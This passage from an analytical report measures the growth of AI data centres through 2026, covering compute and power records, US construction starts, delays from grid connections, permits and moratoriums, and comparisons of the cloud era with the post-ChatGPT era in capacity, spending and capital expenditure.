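The close match is partly due to chance, because efficiency also varies between sites that open at the same time. In September 2024 Google's Papillion campus had about 340 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 1 had about 720, so it took the computing record with little more than half of Papillion's power. More recently, New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips, had more IT power than Abilene but less computing capacity.

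Each trend depends on fewer than a dozen records. To test the computing trend, Epoch AI refitted it 1,000 times, each time randomly varying the data within the expected errors. Nine-tenths of the results were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. The slow end of that range is no faster than the growth in power, so the records alone do not prove that the two rates differ. The separate evidence on chip efficiency makes the difference much more credible.

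Later revisions have barely changed the computing trend. In the June analysis, Prometheus set the record twice, in February and May 2026, with 760,000 H100-equivalents on the later date. Epoch AI now estimates the site's capacity at 419,000 until the end of August, so it never held the record. Without those two points, and with revised figures for other sites and the latest figures for Colossus 2, the doubling time is 6.6 months. The same calculation for power, with the records of October and November 2026 added, gives about 11 months.

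The campuses now under construction suggest that the power record will grow more slowly. The largest project in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Fairwater Wisconsin, which is due to open in May 2028 with 2,263 MW of IT power. If it opens on schedule, the record will have risen 1.8-fold in the year and a half or so since November 2026, whereas doubling every ten months would have more than tripled it. Plans for the site have already slipped. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of facility power by late 2027, but the current plan implies 2.7 to 3.2 GW about half a year later.

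Computing capacity could stay closer to its trend. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that Meta's Louisiana campus will have the computing capacity of 4.1 million H100s in January 2028, 2.8 times the current record, using 1,632 MW of IT power. The record would then be doubling about every nine months, but this depends on chips with more than twice the computing capacity per megawatt of those at Colossus 2. None of Hyperion is running yet. Meta says the cluster will eventually reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone will.

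## Construction starts and operating capacity, 2025 to 2026

The five campuses that Epoch AI expected to reach a gigawatt in 2026 together have less than 6 GW of facility power running. US developers started building 38 GW of data centre capacity in the year to autumn 2026, twice as much as in the year before, according to Cleanview (2026). Quarterly starts more than doubled between spring 2025 and spring 2026, fell by 28% in the summer and picked up again in October.

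### How Cleanview dates a start

Cleanview's analysts check new satellite images of US data centre campuses every month and record when vertical construction begins, meaning work on the foundation and steel. They do not count land clearing.

Each building has its own start date. At Stargate Michigan, which Related Digital is building for Oracle and OpenAI, the first building started in May 2026, the second in June and the third in October, so one campus adds to the totals for two quarters. The capacity figures are probably facility power, because Cleanview lists Abilene at 1,200 MW, which is close to its peak power including cooling and far above its 824 MW of IT power.

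| Period | Capacity started | Buildings | Average building |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | about 5 GW | – | – |
| July to September 2025 | about 5.4 GW | – | – |
| April to June 2026 | 11.7 GW | 96 | 122 MW |
| July to September 2026 | 8.4 GW | 65 | 129 MW |
| October 2026 | 4.6 GW | – | – |

The figure for the third quarter of 2025 is calculated from Cleanview's statement that starts rose 55% over the following year, and the last column is capacity divided by the number of buildings. The average new American building, at 125 MW, has about 96 MW of IT power at the typical peak ratio of 1.3 between total and IT power. That is roughly four to ten times the size of the IEA's conventional data centre.

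Satellite images miss some data centre construction. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings and have no clear visual signature. A refitted factory like xAI's first Memphis site also has no new foundation or steel to photograph, so it could add hundreds of megawatts without a visible construction start.

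Cleanview has dated more than 1,300 buildings since 2017, including nearly every one now under construction, and is still adding to the list. Its data for older years are presumably less complete. If so, the earlier totals will rise, and the increase over the past year will be somewhat less than a doubling.

Cleanview's newsletter gives totals for only the past two years, so the best comparison with the cloud era comes from MSCI's *Capital Trends* (2026), a property-market report. It puts US construction starts at more than 12 GW in 2025, over twice the 2024 level and over ten times the 2020 level, which implies about 1.2 GW in 2020.

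MSCI leaves out data centres that operators build for themselves, which were a large part of cloud-era construction. The tenfold rise applies to the whole industry only if operators' own construction grew as fast as developers' construction. It probably grew more slowly, at least lately, since hyperscale operators' leased capacity has been rising faster than the capacity they own. Cleanview includes operators' own buildings, and its total of about 19 GW for the year to autumn 2025 is higher than MSCI's.

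### From starts to operating capacity

Cleanview counts 65 GW of data centres operating and 58 GW under construction, twice as much as a year earlier. The amount under construction suggests that buildings take roughly two years to finish, because it nearly equals the past two years of starts (38 GW in the past year and 19 GW the year before). If every building opened 12 months after its foundation went in, as the first one at Abilene did, only the past year's 38 GW would still be under construction. At 18 months, the total would be about 48 GW.

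Either the average building takes about two years from foundation to opening, which is longer than the industry usually quotes, or the count includes buildings that have partly opened. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on weekly satellite monitoring of 138 projects, finds that build times have shortened by five months, though only for projects that break ground.

The operating total is a poor guide to how much capacity opened. Cleanview's *Data Centers in the United States* (2026) put the total at 55.3 GW in July, almost 10 GW more than about four months earlier. Work on most of the buildings due to open in that period began when developers were starting at most 19 GW a year, or about 6 GW every four months. Some of the other 4 GW probably came from data centres that were already running when Cleanview found them.

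Construction Dive (2026) provides stronger evidence that Cleanview's coverage has been widening. It found 124% more operating projects in Cleanview's data for 24 August 2026 than in the data for 16 March. Construction Dive describes this as data centre activity strengthening, but the industry cannot have opened more data centres in five months than in all its previous history.

SynMax's sample gives a better estimate for 2025. Its 138 projects total 9 GW, which SynMax says is 82% of US capacity for that year, so the full figure would be about 11 GW. If that means capacity that opened in 2025, much less capacity opened than started construction, as expected when starts are doubling.

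### What the largest operators added

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to an account of the call by 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. That is about 2.25 million chips a year. Estimating how much power they would draw requires an assumption about which chips they are.

Amazon's New Carlisle campus was running about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in October 2025, when its IT power was between 398 and 626 MW, or 0.8 to 1.25 kW per chip. If all the accelerators Amazon is adding used that much power, it would be adding 1.8 to 2.8 GW of IT power a year for AI. If they were all Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, which need about 2 kW each including networking, the figure would be 4.6 GW. These estimates leave out Amazon's ordinary cloud servers, and some of the new chips may replace old ones.

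InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), a Greek summary of the third-quarter report by the property-data firm DatacenterHawk, gives worldwide totals for hyperscale operators as a group. The capacity they lease rose from 37 GW in 2025 to 52 GW in 2026, and the capacity they own rose from 30 GW to 39 GW, a combined increase of 24 GW, or 36%. DatacenterHawk's overall colocation total covers capacity that is built or leased, so the operators' leased capacity may include unfinished halls. The 24 GW is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what entered service.

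In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company lacked "warm shells" (buildings with power and cooling) and might have chips in stock that it could not plug in. *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's Cleanview report on data centres that generate their own electricity, quotes him.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has the most aggressive plan, aiming for 13 GW in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months* (2026). SemiAnalysis calls the target achievable and says it roughly equals everything Google has built since 1999. But it had identified sites for only a little over 9 GW, of which 3.6 GW was under construction. Even with Colossus 1 and 2 added, SpaceX would have to start and finish several more gigawatts within about a year. It built one part of the Colossus 2 complex in about five months, while SemiAnalysis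 says most builders are struggling to reach 8 to 12 months, so it might come closer to its target than another company would.

### Outside the United States

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted 23.1 GW of IT capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) breaks the total down by region.

| Region | Under construction | Sites | Average site |
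|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 17 GW | 311 | 55 MW |
| Asia-Pacific | 3.2 GW | 283 | 11 MW |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 2.9 GW | 258 | 11 MW |

Asia and Europe each have nearly as many building sites as the Americas, but the sites are about a fifth of the size. The average site in Asia or Europe is still the size of a conventional data centre. Arnold says that about three quarters of the capacity is in the United States, but his figure of 15.9 GW for the country is 69% of the total, and the Americas as a whole have 74%. His regional site counts add up to 852, while he gives a worldwide total of 831. Neither error changes the main regional pattern.

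Leasing a year later had a similar regional split. Tenants leased a record 18 GW in the third quarter of 2026, according to DatacenterHawk figures reported in TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). North America accounted for 13.5 GW, Asia-Pacific for 3.4 GW, Europe for 1.1 GW, the Middle East for 232 MW and Latin America for 11 MW.

Synergy Research Group's count of hyperscale sites worldwide has also been growing faster. It rose by 161 in nine months, from 1,136 at the end of 2024 to 1,297 in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a rise of 144 in the whole of 2024. Some of the increase may be older sites that Synergy found late, as happened in 2020. The pipeline grew faster still, from 504 sites to 770, and now equals 59% of the operating total after staying at about 45% for years. The US share of hyperscale capacity rose only from 52% to 55% in three years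 because the existing stock is so large.

European builders are moving north. InfoCom reports that the Nordic countries accounted for 49% of the capacity leased in Europe in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 23% for the five traditional hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Allianz's *Big beautiful data centers* puts the capacity in planning across Europe, the Middle East and Africa at close to 14 GW in mid-2025, almost five times what BloombergNEF found under construction there a few months later.

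China is the largest gap in these figures. Allianz puts its IT load at 4.3 GW in 2025 and projects more than 8 GW by 2030. That increase of about 4 GW over five years would equal five or six weeks of US construction starts at the past year's pace. Such slow growth seems unlikely for a country with three of the nine largest hyperscale operators on Synergy's list (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance), so the Allianz figure probably covers only part of the market. BloombergNEF's low figure for Asia-Pacific may also be incomplete if Chinese projects are harder to find in public records.

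### What slowed work in 2026

The claim that half of the data centres due in 2026 were running late spread widely in the spring. It came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which reported in February that up to 11 GW of capacity due worldwide that year had been announced but showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Data centres take 12 to 18 months to build, so most of that capacity could no longer open on schedule.

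Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, replied for SemiAnalysis that most of those projects were never going to open in 2026. They argue that Sightline took developers' announcements at face value, including some for projects with no financing, tenant or equipment. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its own forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for hyperscale operators' own buildings in North America, and by less than 5% for colocation. SemiAnalysis sells a competing tracker, but Cleanview's numbers fit its view. Developers started a record 11.7 GW in the spring, so it is very unlikely that they were abandoning half their work at the time.

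Some projects really were delayed, though, and the obstacles also affect what developers can start next. In a survey by the law firm Foley, about half of respondents called energy supply the greatest obstacle to building data centres (*2026 Data Center Development Report*, 2026).

Connecting a new data centre to the grid in northern Virginia can take up to seven years, according to Thomas. In Ohio, the utility AEP refused all new data centre agreements from March 2023 to July 2025, and now makes customers pay for 12 years for at least 85% of the capacity they request. In Texas, connection requests from large customers reached 410 GW in April 2026, almost five times the state's record peak demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of data centre demand in that queue "phantom", but utilities still have to study the requests, which slows down the serious ones.

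Developers have responded by moving to places with spare power, and many also plan to build their own gas plants. JLL found that 64% of US capacity under construction was outside the main hubs, as Bisnow reports. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, says the capacity of developers' own gas plants in operation had nearly doubled since June, from about 2 GW, and the capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, from 1.1 GW. Even so, the on-site plants under construction could supply less than a tenth of the 58 GW of data centres being built, and most of the rest will need the grid.

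Brennan Church of the developer Hut 8 told Construction Dive that switchgear, transformers and similar equipment often take 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive, and that a finished building shell cannot operate without them. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for one transformer component, and say that several large manufacturers have already sold the next three to four years of output from their main product lines. Buyers pay deposits to hold a place in the queue, which favours the richest companies.

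DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a data centre in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using prefabricated parts. Late deliveries added two months. Installing the power and cooling equipment then took much longer than putting up the shell, and satellite images from mid-December 2025 showed chillers for half of the building still being installed. The work took 10 or 11 months, which is quick by ordinary standards.

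The best-documented permit case is Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for Oracle and OpenAI that was to generate all its own power. A plant that emits at least 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year faces a stricter federal review. The developers split the generation into two plants and asked for limits of 248.9 and 249.97 tons. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and ordered a public hearing. In April 2026 the developers withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less.

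The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline. In March the state refused the pipeline a route across public land, and in May federal regulators began a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power to 2029, though Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027.

Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports that community opposition stopped 16 US projects in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven a year earlier. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter, according to the Warrington College of Business. Data Center Watch's count is much higher partly because it includes delays. Neither count can be subtracted from Cleanview's construction starts, because most projects that opponents defeat are still at the rezoning stage and have ordered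 no equipment.

**State pauses.** Until the summer, bans on new data centres affected very little construction. SemiAnalysis found no existing data centres in the four Indiana counties that had passed moratoriums, and Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide pause in April, had less than 5 MW planned. That changed in the second half of the year, most clearly in Texas, where much of the new capacity is going. Governor Greg Abbott paused data centre permits and grid approvals while officials review water and power supplies, according to news reports listed by Volts' *Can a developer turn data centers’ reputation around?*.

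Saxena (2026) reports in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* that voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centres on 3 November. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. Those states have 41% of the country's planned capacity. Most of the pledges apply to projects that have not started, so they threaten future starts much more than the 58 GW under way.

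Financing has also become a little tighter. Ben Gagnon, who runs the developer Keel Infrastructure, told investors in November that lenders had become more selective over the previous 90 days and that interest rates were surging, according to Benzinga's *Keel Infrastructure Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). This is one small company's experience, and the change came too late to explain much of a summer slowdown.

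### Was the third-quarter dip a slowdown?

The case for a real slowdown is that developers started 32% fewer buildings, down from 96 to 65, while the average size barely changed. The obstacles described above were all persisting or getting worse, and developers had presumably built on the easiest sites first.

The decline could be a blip, because a few large buildings can move the total. Three of them made up more than a third of October's 4.6 GW: 720 MW at the Monarch campus in West Virginia, 461 MW at Stargate Michigan and 450 MW on the Microsoft site at Abilene. A reader of Cleanview's newsletter pointed out that if those three had started a month earlier, the third quarter would have had 10 GW and the decline in capacity would have been 14%. But that would have added only three buildings to the quarter's 65, so it does little to explain the fall in the number of buildings.

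Demand did not weaken. Tenants leased a record amount in the same quarter, and InfoCom reports that only 1.8% of colocation capacity worldwide was vacant, half as much as a year before. Other trackers have shown dips that did not last. BloombergNEF's count of worldwide starts fell 16% in the third quarter of 2025, which Arnold attributed to late reporting, and Cleanview's record for the United States now shows a small rise in that quarter. CBRE's figure for capacity under construction slipped at the end of 2025, as The Real Deal (2026) reported, but was growing strongly again by mid-2026.

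Combining July to October gives a steadier measure. Developers started 13 GW in those four months, or about 3.25 GW a month, which is almost the same as the average for the past year and about two-thirds more than in the same months of 2025. Starts in the spring had been more than double those of a year earlier, so starts were still growing year on year, but more slowly.

October's figure may overstate the underlying pace of construction starts, because developers who expected a pause after the election had good reason to pour foundations before it. If November and December match October, the fourth quarter will set a record of about 14 GW. A sharp fall in those months, concentrated in the nine states, would suggest that developers had rushed to start early.

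## The two periods compared in number, size, power and money

Every measure of data centre building has risen since the cloud era, but by different amounts. Hyperscale operators open about two and a half times as many sites a year as they did in 2019 and 2020. Five of the largest technology companies expect to invest about five times as much in 2026 as in 2022, and spending on US data centre construction has risen more than sevenfold since ChatGPT's release. Both figures in each row of the table use the same measure and come from the same organisation's data.

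| Measure | Cloud era | Since ChatGPT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale sites opened, worldwide | 55 a year (2019–2020) | 137 (2024) | 2.5 |
| Capacity of the average new hyperscale site, relative to existing ones | about 1.35 times (2017–2021) | almost 2 times (forecast, 2025–2028) | about 1.5 |
| Hyperscale capacity added per quarter, worldwide (Q3 2022 = 1) | 1 (Q3 2022) | 2.7 (Q3 2025) | 2.7 |
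| US construction starts, without operators' own buildings | about 1.2 GW (2020) | over 12 GW (2025) | over 10 |
| US interconnection capacity added | 3.7 GW a year (2018–2022) | 9.2 GW a year (2022–2026) | 2.5 |
| US data centre electricity use | about 140 TWh (2022) | 302 TWh (2026, projected) | 2.2 |
| US data centre construction spending, annual rate | $13.8 billion (November 2022) | $105.2 billion (October 2026) | 7.6 |
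| Capital expenditure of five large companies, worldwide | $155 billion (2022) | $755 billion (2026, forecast) | 4.9 |

The three rows on hyperscale operators come from Synergy Research Group's releases, the construction starts from MSCI, and the electricity and capacity figures from Berkeley Lab. Construction spending is a US Census Bureau series. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* (Cleanview) gives its level when ChatGPT came out, and *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) gives the latest level. Capital expenditure comes from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), an economics working paper that compiles company filings and forecasts.

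### More sites, and much larger ones

The number of sites opening each year probably rose mostly before ChatGPT. Synergy Research Group's total grew by an average of 132 sites a year from 2021 to 2023 and by 144 in 2024. The company described the 137 openings in 2024 as part of a steady trend going back many years.

Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* gives a total of 1,360 sites at the end of 2025, 224 more than a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from wider coverage, because Synergy tracked 19 companies at the start of 2025 and 21 by the end. Oracle, which runs many small sites, may be one of the additions, since it was not among the leading companies that Synergy named in March 2025 but ranked seventh in December. Openings in 2025 were probably between 137, the number in 2024, and 224.

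Capacity grew much faster. According to Synergy Research Group, the capacity that hyperscale operators added each quarter rose by 170% in the three years to the third quarter of 2025. Their quarterly capital expenditure rose by a similar proportion, almost 180%, to $142 billion, which implies about $51 billion in the third quarter of 2022.

Over the same period, the number of sites added per year rose by between 4% and 70%, depending on how many of the 2025 additions were new sites. Since the capacity added per year grew 2.7-fold, the average new site works out at 1.6 to 2.6 times as large as in 2022. The true figure may be a little lower, because some of the capacity came from extending or refitting old sites.

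Sites were already getting larger in the cloud era, but more slowly. At the pace of the years to autumn 2021, the number of sites grew by 74% in the time it took capacity to double, so a new site had on average about 1.35 times the capacity of an existing one. Synergy Research Group expected new sites in 2025 to 2028 to have almost double the capacity of existing ones.

New data centres have more power than earlier ones, but not more floor space. ConstructConnect, a construction-software company that tracks US projects, found that the average new data centre shrank from 660,000 to 623,000 square feet in the year to November 2025. Data Center Frontier reported that requests for 36 MW were a novelty in 2021. By contrast, the average US building started in mid-2026 has roughly 96 MW of IT power.

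The data centre industry as a whole has grown more slowly than hyperscale capacity. Data centres on companies' own premises held 56% of the world's capacity in 2018 and 32% at the end of 2025, and Synergy says their capacity hardly grew for much of that time. If it did not grow at all, the world's total capacity rose by 75% (56 ÷ 32) in about seven years, or roughly 8% a year. Hyperscale capacity more than quadrupled over a similar period.

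### Gigawatts added and percentage growth

The longest comparison of power comes from Berkeley Lab's electricity estimates. From 2018 to 2023, use rose by 20 TWh a year, equivalent to adding 2.3 GW of average draw each year, or 4.6 GW of interconnection capacity at 50% utilisation. The table applies the same conversion to each period.

| Period | Electricity use | Average draw added per year | Capacity added per year | Growth per year |
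|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2018 | 58 to 76 TWh | 0.5 GW | 1.0 GW | 7% |
| 2018 to 2023 | 76 to 176 TWh | 2.3 GW | 4.6 GW | 18% |
| 2024 to 2030 (forecast) | 192 to 649 TWh | 8.7 GW | 17.4 GW | 22% |

In the two right-hand columns, capacity added per year rises 4.5-fold from the first period to the second and another 3.8-fold to the third, while the growth rate more than doubles and then rises by only four percentage points. The years after ChatGPT look like a break with the past when judged by gigawatts added, but the big change in percentage growth came around 2018, and the AI boom has mostly continued it.

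The choice of periods causes part of the confusion, because ChatGPT's release falls near the end of the middle one and most of the last one has not happened yet. Comparing the four years on either side of 2022 is fairer. US data centres used 130 to 150 TWh in 2022. Smith and colleagues put growth at 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would raise annual use from 192 TWh in 2024 to 234 TWh in 2025 and 302 TWh in 2026.

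If data centres used 140 TWh in 2022, the midpoint estimate, they needed 3.7 GW of extra interconnection capacity a year from 2018 to 2022 and 9.2 GW a year from 2022 to 2026, or 2.5 times as much. Annual growth rose from about 16% to 21%. These results depend heavily on the 2022 figure. At 130 TWh, the additions rose 3.2-fold and growth rose from 14% to 23%. At 150 TWh, the additions rose 2.1-fold and growth barely changed, from 18.5% to 19%.

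Steady percentage growth alone can produce much of the rise in additions. If electricity use by US data centres had grown 18% a year from 2018, it would have reached 286 TWh in 2026, 5% below the projected 302 TWh.

That test slightly understates AI's effect, because the 18% average includes 2023, when AI servers were already arriving in large numbers. Extending the 2018 to 2022 growth rate instead gives 258 TWh for 2026, and the projection is 17% above that. The gap is 36% with the low estimate for 2022 and 2% with the high one. Electricity use alone is therefore fairly weak evidence of a break after 2022.

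The absolute figure matters most to power suppliers, because factories make a limited number of transformers a year and utilities can build only so many substations. Connecting 17.4 GW a year takes nearly four times as much equipment as connecting 4.6 GW, even if the growth rates are similar. Percentages are better for judging whether the pattern of demand growth has changed, and for spotting forecasts that require unprecedented growth. They can mislead when the starting total is small, or flat as US electricity use was until 2016.

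Assuming 50% utilisation does not affect the ratios as long as utilisation stays constant. Smith and colleagues note that the industry is trying to raise it. If it rose from 50% in 2024 to 60% in 2030, the country would need about 13 GW of new capacity a year, which is 2.9 times the 2018 to 2023 rate instead of 3.8 times.

The comparison with 2014 to 2018 is the least reliable, because the figures are net of closures and companies were closing server rooms throughout those years. The forecast net additions are 17 times those of that period, but the ratio for actual construction must be much smaller.

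### Spending on buildings

Construction spending shows a much sharper break between the two periods. The Census Bureau began to publish a separate estimate for data centres in July 2024, after years of requests from contractors, according to NAIOP's *Diving Deeper Into Construction Spending*. Until then it counted them as private office construction. The series goes back to January 2014 and measures the value of work done each month, scaled up to a full year.

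| Month | Annual rate | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | $1.6 billion | – |
| January 2021 | $9.3 billion | 28% |
| November 2022 | $13.8 billion | 24% |
| August 2025 | $49.1 billion | 59% |
| October 2026 | $105.2 billion | 92% |

The figures for January 2021 and August 2025 come from Tom's Hardware's *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (2026). Peck reports that spending rose by at least 8% in each of the five months to October 2026. More than two-thirds of private office construction spending now goes to data centres, up from 11% before the pandemic. Spending on ordinary offices fell from a peak of almost $73 billion in February 2020 to $45.9 billion.

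Here the percentages and the dollar figures show the same pattern, because construction spending covers only what is built each year, while electricity use reflects everything built so far. Doubling construction adds only modestly to the total in the first year. Spending should therefore be compared with the capacity added each year, which also rose sharply.

Spending rose 7.6-fold from November 2022 to October 2026, while Berkeley Lab's estimates imply that capacity additions rose only about 2.5-fold between the two four-year periods. Most of the gap is probably due to timing, because the October 2026 figure covers a single month after a steep rise, and much of the money paid for buildings that will open in 2027 or later.

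The Census Bureau also revises its estimates, and recent revisions have been large. In June 2026, The Real Deal's *Despite headwinds, data center construction hits record* (2026) reported that spending had passed $50 billion for the first time in April, but in the current data it was already about $54 billion in October 2025. Early in 2026, the economics newsletter Apricitas (2026) reported a record of just over $42 billion for August 2025, a figure the Census Bureau has since raised by about a sixth.

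The $13.8 billion for November 2022 also comes from an older edition. An upward revision would reduce the 7.6-fold increase, though this revision is probably smaller. Pre-revision figures in Richter's *Construction Spending on Data Centers, Factories, Powerplants, and Office Buildings* (2026) imply $9.2 billion for 2020, close to the current figure for January 2021.

Inflation accounts for little of the growth in data centre spending since ChatGPT's release, but for much of the growth just before it. Richter reports that a government price index for non-residential construction rose 41% from 2021 to 2025, including 34% in the first two years. Spending on data centres rose 49% between January 2021 and November 2022. Adjusted for the 34% rise in prices (1.49 / 1.34), it grew only about 11% in those 22 months, or 6% a year.

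By contrast, prices rose only about 5% from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025. They began to climb again around October 2025. Even if they rose by another 10% in the first ten months of 2026, spending since ChatGPT's release would still be up 6.6-fold in real terms. After adjusting for prices, construction spending is the strongest evidence of a break after 2022.

A general price index may understate the rise in the cost of a data centre. ConstructConnect found that the average cost per square foot rose 80% in the year to November 2025, from $534 to $960. Some of that rise reflects more power per square foot rather than inflation, because dense AI halls need far more cooling and electrical equipment for the same floor area, and the Census Bureau counts built-in equipment as construction. If the whole rise were inflation, most of the recent growth in spending would disappear after adjusting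 for prices.

Cost per gigawatt is a better check. ConstructConnect estimates that US projects worth $77.7 billion started in 2025, 2.9 times the 2024 value (Thorpe, 2026, *Data Center Construction Boom Continues*). MSCI found that the capacity of new projects slightly more than doubled. Together, the two estimates suggest that the cost per gigawatt rose by less than half. This is rough, because MSCI leaves out operators' own buildings, and a few unusually expensive projects could account for much of the increase.

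### Capital expenditure and its share of the economy

A data centre's building costs less than the equipment inside it. Census figures leave out the servers and racks, and count the power plants built to supply data centres in a separate category. Apricitas put US investment in computers and related equipment at more than $270 billion a year in early 2026, over six times the spending on data centre buildings, but that total includes office computers. The increases since ChatGPT's release are a better guide. Annual spending rose by about $117 billion for computers and $28 billion for buildings, a ratio of roughly four to one.

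Company accounts cover both. Wachter and Wachter add up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | – |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

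Spending fell slightly in the year after ChatGPT's release because Amazon cut its own from $64 billion to $53 billion. The other four companies together spent 7% more. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery equipment, so a change in its retail business can hide a change in data centres. The five companies' combined spending then grew 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and is forecast to grow 98% in 2026.

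The five companies' spending is forecast to reach 4.9 times its 2022 level in 2026, a smaller increase than the 7.6-fold rise in US construction. This is partly because the 2022 figure already included a lot of spending unrelated to data centres, and partly because these companies now rent many of their buildings from developers, whose construction costs do not appear in the tenants' accounts in the same way. The five-company total also excludes xAI and specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which Wachter and Wachter say added about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025.

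Wachter and Wachter compare the forecast for 2026, 2.4% of GDP, with the late-1990s peak of the telecommunications boom, about 1.5%, and conclude that AI investment will surpass it "by a wide margin". The margin is narrower, because the 2.4% figure divides the companies' worldwide spending by American GDP. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of hyperscale operators' capital expenditure is in the United States, which would reduce the 2026 share to 1.7%. That share still includes spending on warehouses and on data centres that are not for AI.

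Epoch AI's own estimate of the boom's share of GDP tries to leave out computers that companies would have bought anyway. It extends the 2015 to 2022 trend in computer investment, as a share of GDP, to the present and attributes anything above that trend to AI. It then adds Census figures for spending on data centre construction and an estimate for networking equipment. The method is sensible, but it assumes that companies' other computer spending stayed on trend, so it misses some AI spending if they cut back on office computers to pay for AI.

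A simpler calculation, using 2022 levels instead of a trend, gives a rough figure of 0.5% of GDP for late 2025, from an extra $117 billion a year for computers and $28 billion for buildings. Company accounts show that the five companies' annual spending rose by $226 billion between 2022 and 2025, and 70% of that is also about 0.5% of GDP. The match is partly luck, because the first calculation omits networking equipment and adjusts computer spending for inflation, while the second includes warehouses. Still, it suggests that the boom's addition to US investment in 2025 was less than half of the companies' worldwide spending, which equalled 1.2% of GDP.

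Spending on data centre buildings alone rose from 0.05% of GDP in November 2022 to 0.33% in October 2026, a sixfold increase after allowing for economic growth and general inflation.

### Changing the base year

The ratios also depend on which year stands for the cloud era. The next table recalculates five of them with a different base.

| Measure | Base used above | Ratio | Different base | Ratio |
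|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale sites added, 2024 | openings in 2019–2020 | 2.5 | rise in the total, 2021 | 1.1 |
| Hyperscale capacity added per quarter, Q3 2025 | Q3 2022 | 2.7 | 2018 | 5 |
| US capacity added per year, 2022–2026 | 2018–2022 | 2.5 | 2014–2018 | 9 |
| US construction spending, October 2026 | November 2022 | 7.6 | January 2021 | 11.4 |
| Five companies' capital expenditure, 2026 | 2022 | 4.9 | 2024 | 3.3 |

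The 2018 comparison for hyperscale capacity comes from CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300*, which quotes Dinsdale. The ratio of 1.1 for sites compares the rise of 144 in Synergy's total in 2024 with the rise of 131 in 2021. The ratio for US capacity varies most with the period chosen, because 2014 to 2018 includes the two flat years. A writer could use that period to claim an unprecedented boom, with building nine times as fast, or count sites to claim that the pace has barely changed.

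Annual growth rates are less sensitive to the length of each period. The capacity that hyperscale operators added each quarter rose fivefold from 2018 to late 2025, including a 2.7-fold rise in the last three years. That implies a rise of about 1.85-fold before ChatGPT's release, or roughly 15% a year, and growth of 39% a year afterwards. Growth in construction spending also accelerated, from 24–28% a year before the release to 59% and then 92%. In October 2026 spending was 94% higher than a year earlier, but this was only the third-largest such rise since 2014, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026), so spending has grown faster in short bursts from smaller totals.

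Growth in total hyperscale capacity, which includes everything built earlier, sped up later. Capacity grew by about 19% a year both in the years to autumn 2021 and in the four years to the end of 2023. In the year to August 2026 it grew by 36%, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). DatacenterHawk also found a 36% rise between 2025 and 2026 in the capacity that hyperscale operators own and lease. Capacity doubles in about two and a quarter years at 36% annual growth, compared with about four years at 19%.

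The choice of starting month can matter nearly as much as the choice of year. By ConstructConnect's figures, US projects started in 2025 were worth about 20 times the 2021 total, which works out at $3.9 billion. But Thorpe reports that starts averaged around $500 million a month in mid-2021, and the increase from that base is 13-fold. The monthly figures appear to be averages over the previous year, so moving the base by about six months changes the ratio by a third.

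Arnold found that construction began on 3.8 GW of capacity worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, 58% above the quarterly average for the decade so far. That average, about 2.4 GW, includes the boom years of 2024 and 2025, so the increase over the 2020 to 2022 average would be larger.

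## Why estimates of the same build-out differ

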